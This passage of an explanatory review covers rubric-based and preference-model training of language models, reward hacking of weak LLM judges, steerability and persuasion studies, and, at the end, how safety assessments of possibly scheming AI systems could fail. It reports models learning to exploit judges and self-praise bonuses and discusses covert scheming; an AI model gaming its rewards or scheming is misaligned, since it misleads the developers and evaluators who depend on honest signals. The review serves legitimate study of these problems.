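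Larger preference models and more comparisons both helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and worked much like stopping training early. These results come from GPT-3-era models, and no person judged the answers whose quality supposedly fell.

### Pooling people who want different things

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer the same score for every reader. If 60% of readers strongly prefer a two-page report and 40% strongly prefer a ten-page one, the two-page version scores about 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if every reader were nearly indifferent and chose the two-page version 60% of the time. A model trained extensively to maximize this score will write two pages for everyone, including the readers who strongly prefer ten.

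With more than two options, a preference model can rank the majority's favourite below another answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55% of readers rank a two-page report first, a four-page one second and a ten-page one last, while the other 45% prefer four pages, then ten, then two. The four-page report gets the highest score because every reader prefers it to the ten-page one, while only 55% prefer the two-page report to either alternative.

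| Version | Beats 2 pages | Beats 4 pages | Beats 10 pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pages | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 pages | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| 10 pages | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The four-page report gets the highest score, although most readers prefer the two-page one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options with deep support. That may be a reasonable compromise here, but the result depends on which options the raters happened to compare. Without the ten-page version, the two-page report would win by 55% to 45%.

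*Distributional Preference Learning* notes that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 55% could pretend to like four pages least. The four-page report's average would fall to 45% and the ten-page report's would rise to 50%, so the two-page report would win with 55%.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that preference models often put about as large a gap between the scores of two responses when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. In theory, the gap should be small when raters are closely split. A language model trained on the models' actual scores gets no signal that a question is contested.

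### Turning a rubric into a reward

A preference model's score doesn't show why an answer did well. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, describe a shift from such single scores towards explicit criteria. In rubric-based training, each request comes with its own criteria and weights, which a language model has usually written. The model in training writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

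R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

As with automatic checks, training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, μ. The most common version also divides by the standard deviation, σ:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Training against an automatic check is a special case with one criterion and a program as the judge.

For example, suppose someone asks a model about a severe headache. The rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care if the headache came on suddenly, 3 for naming both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs, and 2 for asking about current medicines. An answer that gives the advice about urgent care and mentions fever but not a stiff neck meets only the first criterion, so its reward should be 5/10 = 0.5. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion too, the reward is 8/10 = 0.8.

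| Answer | Criteria met | Correct reward | Reward given | Correct advantage | Advantage given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.58 | +1.35 |
| B | First and third | 0.7 | 0.7 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| C | First | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| D | First | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

With correct grading, training would encourage only B, the best answer. The judge's single mistake makes A the most strongly encouraged answer in the group and cuts the encouragement for B by two thirds. If the judge makes this mistake regularly, the model will learn to name one warning sign and stop.

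### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake drives training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded some of the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades never affected the training.

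Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
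|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

The 65% figure covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of all credits were wrong. Late in training, fewer real improvements may remain, so mistakes can form a larger share of new credits. On the other hand, requiring all three panel members to reject a credit probably makes the rate too low. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

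The panel is made up of language models. Measured against pass-or-fail verdicts by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak judge about 75. The answers they judged came from older models that had not trained against either judge. The five-point gap can matter more during training, which steers a model towards the cases its judge gets wrong. The weak judge gave two to four times as many false credits as the strong one before training, and about seven times as many exploited credits across the training runs.

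Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort all 53,447 exploited credits by the kind of mistake involved. The examples below use the headache rubric.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer names fever but not a stiff neck |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer says "take this seriously", and the judge counts it as advice to get urgent care |
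| Matching the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses painkillers in general, and the judge counts it as asking about current medicines |

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many of the mistakes in the first row, although the study didn't test this.

Two other studies found similar problems. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers separately. On a set of difficult medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

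Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bias to the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the model learned to earn the bonus while the judge's ordinary score levelled off or fell. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, the test of medical answers. It scored 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Because the researchers controlled the bias, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two judges that differ in many ways.

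### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge does not help with faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they graded without them.

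The scores without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long as the original's, possibly because of the rubrics used in training. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The headache rubric has the same bias, so a long answer could meet all three of its criteria while falsely claiming that every fever with a headache means meningitis.

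This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. The result also depends on the instructions for the graders without rubrics, who were told to score conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. No doctor or patient compared the two sets of answers, so it isn't certain that people would have preferred the shorter ones.

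The strong judge still helped. In both fields, overall quality fell less than half as much as it did with the weak judge. The trained model's best result was in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons without rubrics.

### A warning sign from the model's own probabilities

Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs only the model being trained. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each word of those answers, with and without the rubric in its instructions. The self-internalization gap is the average difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.

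Suppose the model gives a typical word a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap narrows to about −0.08. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would with the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, around when the panel's reward peaked. The training judge's score kept rising, so it did not indicate when to stop. In medicine, stopping at the gap's best point would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its peak across the three model sizes, compared with 0.45–1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

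The gap measures how closely the model's writing matches answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but graders without the rubric still preferred the original model.

The same experiment showed that the original model mostly lacked information about the grading criteria. It could already meet most of them when its instructions included the rubric, and earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine this way before any training. Without the rubric, it never came close to that score during training.

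### Evidence that rubric training works

Rubrics can still produce a much better reward than an overall mark given without them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, based on reference answers. They then used the criteria to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In their best version, a judge model read the criteria and gave each response one mark from 1 to 10. The trained model's HealthBench score was up to 31% higher (relative) than that of a model trained on marks from a judge without criteria.

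GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training and also graded these HealthBench results. The HealthBench criteria came from physicians, but Mahmoud and colleagues later found this judge easy to exploit, so some of the gain may not be real. A relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is harder to dismiss because the questions have an answer key.

Most of the benefit may come from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, training with an overall mark produced a HealthBench score of 23.9%, and letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse than using criteria written for each one.

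*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed human evaluation. The paper trains a model to write research plans, which are slow and expensive to test by experiment. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. Qwen3-30B then wrote plans without seeing the criteria, and a frozen copy of the same model used the criteria to grade them. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. Plans longer than 750 words lost marks.

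Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% (±5.3 points) of judgements.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
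| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but also more complicated. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar in medicine, except that here the experts thought the added thoroughness justified the added complexity. The length limit may have helped.

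All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's on two. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3. The study is therefore good evidence of an average improvement, but little evidence that experts agreed about which particular plans were better. Verdicts from three leading language models also agreed only weakly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.297). Goel and colleagues report similar gains for medical research and other sciences, but those language models were the only judges there, and nobody carried out any of the study's plans.

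People also judged two systems from 2026. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction, using the original version of the model as the judge. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs, about twice as often as if each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model on simulated patients. In a blind comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model's management plan in 75.3% of cases and its diagnosis in 66.0%.

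| Judged by | Evidence of improvement | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | Machine learning plans (Goel and colleagues), stories (Motwani and colleagues), clinical cases (*ResidencyRL*) | Plans less clear and less feasible (Goel and colleagues) |
| Only language models | HealthBench answers (Gunjal and colleagues), plans in other sciences (Goel and colleagues) | Falling quality late in training (Gao and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) |
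| An answer key | Multiple-choice science (Gunjal and colleagues) | – |

Human evaluators have confirmed some of the gains, but the evidence that long training makes answers worse overall comes from language models' ratings. Both findings can be true, because developers can stop training before the decline. Goel and colleagues saw their training judge's scores diverge from those of a stronger model after about step 120, so they gave the experts plans from step 100. Their result shows what rubric training can achieve when developers monitor for over-optimisation.

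### Making the reward harder to exploit

Several methods from 2026 change the reward so that training can continue for longer. Yang and colleagues remove a random selection of criteria from the rubric at every step, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the separate judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score at any point in training rose by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 points in science, so a developer who can already tell when to stop would gain little from this method.

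Motwani and colleagues start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps, giving half the weight to the newest. In their tests with a single criterion, overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. They also compare stories with each other instead of marking them individually. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats, so a story that beats five of seven others gets 5/7.

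Comparisons mattered much more for fiction than for medicine. When the researchers went back to using marks instead of comparisons, the trained model's win rate against the original on one fiction test fell from 73.9% to 55.7%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. On HealthBench, the gain fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers suggest that a judge can mark a medical criterion, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, without a comparison, but that it is harder to mark the clarity of a plot on its own. If they are right, developers should choose the form of the reward separately for each criterion.

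*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't fill in what the answer left out. An LLM judge assesses only the remaining criteria. An answer gets no reward if it clearly fails an essential criterion. In the headache example, an answer that met the second and third criteria but never advised urgent care would get 0 instead of 0.5.

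This method raised average scores on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on final answers alone. Most of those tests have fixed answers, so the results show that the method helps with partly checkable tasks but don't show that it improves taste or style. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

Experts can also check a rubric before it is used for training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, the researchers tested whether an LLM judge using these criteria agreed with held-out expert grades.

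The reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. Rewards differed within 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% when the reward was a simple pass or fail, so the model could learn from many more of its attempts. The share of questions with an answer in the top three search results, which is measured without a judge, rose by up to 6%. The experts graded only rewrites from before training. Because training can produce new kinds of output that the judge scores too highly, experts would also need to grade a sample of later rewrites.

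## Steering a model towards a subjective standard

Training affects how a model writes for everyone, but a user usually wants one output to meet one standard. Suppose the manager has written a 400-word memo asking her board for a bigger budget. She could ask a model to cut it to at most 200 words, or to make it more persuasive. Controllability is how reliably people can move a model's outputs to a chosen standard and tell whether the outputs have moved. Steering an output takes three steps, and the two requests differ at each.

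| Step | "At most 200 words" | "More persuasive" |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the standard | The request is a complete success criterion | The request doesn't specify whom to persuade, or what the memo may sacrifice |
| Moving the output | Models usually manage it | Some instructions work better than others, and it is hard to guess which |
| Telling whether it moved | Count the words | Compare the opinions of people who read the memo with those of people who didn't |

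Length can be hard to control. In *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of instructions about length, GPT-4o scored 97.0 on "at most" limits but 49.1 on exact lengths, which it missed by 31% on average. An upper limit is easier partly because any shorter text also meets it. But when a model misses a length target, anyone can measure the error and ask again.

Researchers can measure persuasion too, but it takes far more resources. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 British adults across three experiments, then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group. The simplest instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. An instruction to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some instructions based on research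 into persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, moved opinion less than the simplest one. The manager couldn't run this kind of test because she has only one memo and one board.

The most persuasive instruction also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make information up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect rather than the reason the instruction worked. The manager would care about accuracy, but the standard "more persuasive" doesn't include it.

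### Missing the target and changing other things

A model can therefore fail in two ways: it can miss the target, or it can change qualities that nobody asked it to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure these separately, calling the first miscalibration and the second side effects. They score each text from 0 to 1 on several qualities, which makes the original text, the request and the rewrite three points in space. Then

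miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effects = movement at right angles to the requested direction / total movement

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. A user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, and the model's rewrite scores 0.6 and 0.7. The rewrite is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in difficulty, so its miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Both scores rose by 0.3, a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, or 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

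In the main experiment, models rewrote 64 texts in response to 32 requests each. Formulas measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and each request concerned three of the four. Larger models missed the target by less. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects barely decreased, and the best model's median side effect was 0.718, about the same as in the example above. When asked to make a text harder to read, models also tended to make it more formal. Llama 3.3 did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as "harder to read but less formal".

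More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one reduced both errors, though doubling the number of rewrites helped only slightly each time. Chang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a simpler version of the task, with two qualities and one requested change. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

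| Training reward | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Hitting the target only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding only one of the two qualities made the other worse, much as training against a rubric can damage qualities the rubric omits. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because it returned the text unchanged 13% of the time. Selecting the best rewrite and training both require a program that can score every quality, and no program can score how persuasive a particular board will find a memo. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may have smaller side effects.

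Side effects also occur in ordinary editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models from three companies rewrote personal stories with fewer first-person pronouns and longer words. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced such changes by about a third.

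### Getting a value on request

A model may be able to produce every value of a quality but not the one a user asks for, just as a shower can reach every temperature but have a badly marked dial. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) separates these abilities using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. A value is reachable from a given starting conversation if some instruction produces it. A model is controllable over a range if it can reach every value in the range from every starting conversation. The paper's experiments relax this to at least 90% of starting conversations. A model is calibrated if asking for a value produces that value.

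Gemma3-4B, a small model, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for very short texts of a given length, but poorly calibrated on formality. Cheng and colleagues asked models for stories with a target formality score between 0 and 1, and told them the actual score after each attempt. Without examples, none of the three small models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, two did, but they often overshot the target despite the feedback. Larger models did better, but even a 14-billion-parameter model tested without examples missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

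Some of this difficulty may come from the wording of the standard. Everyone understands "five words" the same way, but a formality of 0.3 is whatever the researchers' scoring model rates as 0.3. Examples show how the scale works, which may be why they helped two of the models more than feedback did.

### Fitting a model to one expert

If the standard is one expert's judgement, an obvious way to state it is to ask the expert for criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. They adapted LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to predict each expert's scores, and counted only exact matches as correct.

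The study compared a plain prompt, a prompt with a few scored examples, fine-tuning (further training on the expert's scores) and model editing. Editing makes a narrow change to a model's parameters, and researchers have mostly used it to correct facts. In this study, the editing method used a few scored examples and a description of the expert's professional background.

| Method | Average accuracy | Range across experts |
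|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 16.1% | 2.3–33.8% |
| Prompt with examples | 27.1% | 10.9–43.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 33.3% | 21.5–45.9% |
| Editing | 29.4% | 20.3–38.6% |

Editing gave the best result for five of the nine experts, but its lead was less than two points for four of those five. Fine-tuning sometimes won by much more, with a lead of 26 points for one expert. However, the methods may not have been tested on the same items. One expert's percentages fit a test of 43 scores for the plain prompt and editing, but 55 for the other two methods.

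Lin and colleagues then added each expert's stated criteria to the editing method. Accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Across all nine, it fell by an average of 3.2 points, and only one expert's accuracy fell by more than 5. When they also added the experts' explanations of example scores, average accuracy was 5.1 points lower than when editing with background alone. They suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words.

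The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The drops are small enough that chance could explain many of them. One expert's percentages fit a total of 43 scores, so that expert's drop of 2.3 points would be a single score. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time.

The method is another possible cause. The researchers added the criteria only when editing the model and never tested them in a prompt. A technique built for correcting facts may work poorly for a scoring policy, even one that is easy to write down. In *RubricBench*, models judged much more accurately when their prompts included human-written criteria. The model in Lin and colleagues' experiment was also small and had only a few examples from each expert.

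The criteria may have been inaccurate, because the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals and, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, may have been rationalising decisions they had made on other grounds. Their standards may also have changed. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are very uncertain because they could come from as few as eight scores. If they are typical, though, experts matched their own earlier scores only slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did.

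Accuracy also varied greatly between qualities. Across the editing runs, it averaged 33–36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4–10% for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues argue that a reader can judge the easier qualities from the proposal's text, whereas the harder ones require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since judging it often requires outside knowledge too.

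### How far words can carry a standard

A better test of what can be put into words is how much of a standard one model can pass to another. Spangher and colleagues ran this test on 1,270 concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labeled texts according to a prompt about the concept. A second model saw only the texts and labels, and wrote a prompt to explain them. The researchers then applied both prompts to new texts and measured how closely the resulting labels matched.

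They repeated this with 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters to see how the match changed with capability. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| As models become more capable | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The match reaches the level for simple rules | 321 | How a joke sets up its punchline |
| The match is still improving | 884 | Whether a story's world is coherent |
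| The match levels off below that level | 65 | Comic voice |

The 65 concepts that level off are about 5% of the total. Many concern identity and social groups, for example a community's in-jokes. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the other 14 models, didn't reach the level for simple rules on any of the 65.

Showing the second party examples barely helped to overcome the limits of words. Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompts for 449 concepts. When half the texts are labelled "yes", a perfect match carries 1 bit of information. The examples added 0.006 bits on average with two larger models and slightly reduced the match with three smaller ones.

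People can often agree on the concepts that models fail to pass on. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of them. For example, annotators agreed fairly well on who a dark-humour meme was mocking (kappa = 0.72). These limits therefore apply to this kind of model, not to language in general.

A good match between models also doesn't show that they apply the concept as people do. The method uses no human labels, so it can reward a wrong rule if the second model can restate it. The 884 improving concepts are only forecast to reach the level for simple rules eventually. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that most standards are too tacit to write down. Innovativeness may be an exception, since it was the hardest quality for Lin and colleagues' model and "originality of premise" is one of the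 65 concepts that level off.

### When reasoning helps

Developers often improve a model's answers by having it reason first. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested whether this helps with four yes-or-no judgements at Netflix, using human annotators' labels as the standard. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, without reasoning and then with it. The researchers don't name the commercial model.

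| Judgement | Commercial model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a query break the sensitivity guidelines? | 90.1 → 88.7 | 70.7 → 72.4 | 74.8 → 80.5 |
| Does a response comply with them? | 62.2 → 61.9 | 55.5 → 64.6 | 56.1 → 52.0 |
| Does a text response answer the query? | 89.2 → 87.6 | 40.2 → 46.5 | 45.8 → 51.2 |
| Does a suggested title answer the query? | 51.3 → 52.0 | 50.5 → 51.8 | 54.4 → 53.9 |

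Reasoning helped Mistral on every task and Qwen on two. It changed the commercial model's scores by less than two points, and scores typically varied by up to one point between runs. Reasoning did the clearest harm when the commercial model used a majority vote over eight attempts to judge whether responses complied with the guidelines. Its score was 69.0 without reasoning and 57.4 with it.

Dong and colleagues argue that models trained heavily on mathematics apply the wrong kind of reasoning to human questions. This would fit the difference between Qwen and Mistral, but those models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the amount of mathematical training.

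They also used reinforcement learning to reward the two open models for matching the annotators' labels. Mistral improved on all four tasks, while Qwen got worse on three. On the query task, Qwen's average reasoning shrank from about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, and its score fell from 80.5 to 74.9. Simply rewarding length made Qwen write nonsense until it reached the maximum length. Giving a length bonus only for correct answers, up to about 1,000 tokens, raised the score to 85.1.

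The style of reasoning may matter more than whether the model reasons at all. When the commercial model reasoned as each of 1,500 invented personas on one of the sensitivity tasks, its scores ranged from 41.6 to 79.2. The researchers suggest training a model to choose a suitable persona for each question. They chose the best persona using the same items they scored it on, so it would probably score lower on new ones. A low score may also reflect a reasonable disagreement with Netflix's annotators about what is sensitive, so someone must decide whose judgement counts before choosing a persona.

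### Finding objectives that nobody wrote down

Users often don't say what they want, because writing it down takes effort or they haven't worked it out. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a model infer the user's objective from what is on their screen. If the manager had her memo open beside last year's accounts, the system might infer the objective "justify the increase using last year's spending". It would then generate several suggestions, grade each one against that objective and show her the best. She could also see the objective and correct it.

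In an experiment with 205 people and 410 examples of their own work, participants rated the inferred objectives 1.92 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to +3. They preferred the resulting outputs to a standard model's in 66–71% of comparisons. In a study of 14 people, the rates were 71–86%. These are good results for stating a standard, but people may accept a plausible objective when shown one, even if they had something else in mind. If the inferred objective is wrong and the user doesn't notice, the system will select outputs for the wrong purpose.

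Developers have a similar problem after training, because a reward model's scores don't reveal which qualities it has encouraged. *Obj-Disco*, a method that Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, works backwards from the reward to a list of objectives in plain language. It uses copies of the model saved at different points in training. A language model reads how the answers changed and proposes objectives that might explain the reward, such as "gives shorter summaries". The method keeps the proposal that explains most of what remains unexplained, checks that other language models can score it consistently from its description, and repeats. The result approximates the reward as a weighted sum:

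reward ≈ w₁ × objective₁ + w₂ × objective₂ + …

This reverses the formula for a rubric reward, since the developer is now trying to find the criteria and weights. In tests where the researchers knew the true objectives, the method captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour, and it did about as well on widely used reward models. In a case study of safety training, it showed that the reward also encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more freely, an effect that other methods rarely detected.

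The method can help a developer tell whether training changed a model as intended, but only if the developer has the reward scores and saved copies of the model. An objective that predicts the reward well may only be correlated with the quality that earned it. In studies with human participants, *Obj-Disco*'s objectives identified what had changed the model's behaviour better than those from competing methods did. A rare but harmful incentive could still account for part of the reward that the list of objectives leaves unexplained.

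## When expert judgement is itself unreliable

Rubrics, preference models and methods for steering a model all use human judgement as the standard, so they reproduce any mistake the judges share. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a study. If they miss flaws for unrelated reasons, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if they all learned the same faulty method, all five could miss it 20% of the time.

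### Wrong judgement and vague criteria

The tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise lack clear criteria, and people get them systematically wrong. The bus photograph task also lacks clear criteria, but people's answers about buses are accurate, so a developer can train a model on them. Disagreement is a separate problem. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed only about half the time. They may have judged badly or wanted different things, but they can't all have been making the same mistake.

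The difficulty can also depend on who is judging. In a security proof, a cryptographer may quickly see a flaw that other mathematicians would miss. If no specialist can see a flaw, people usually discover it only when new evidence arrives. Bowkis and colleagues observe that correction through new evidence works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

### Judging whether a new AI system is safe

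Bowkis and colleagues mainly consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help researchers assess the next. The research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue from six main premises that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

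The first premise is that a safety assessment depends on judgement. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the new system. The second premise is that people are systematically wrong in some of these judgements.

The third concerns training. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The same process makes a model over-optimise a preference model's score, except that here the faulty judge is a person.

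Fourth, AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

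The fifth premise is that errors will be correlated, because the agents share training data and parameters and the papers share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming. As an invented example, suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the new system is not scheming as if it is. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability of scheming is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about fifty, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

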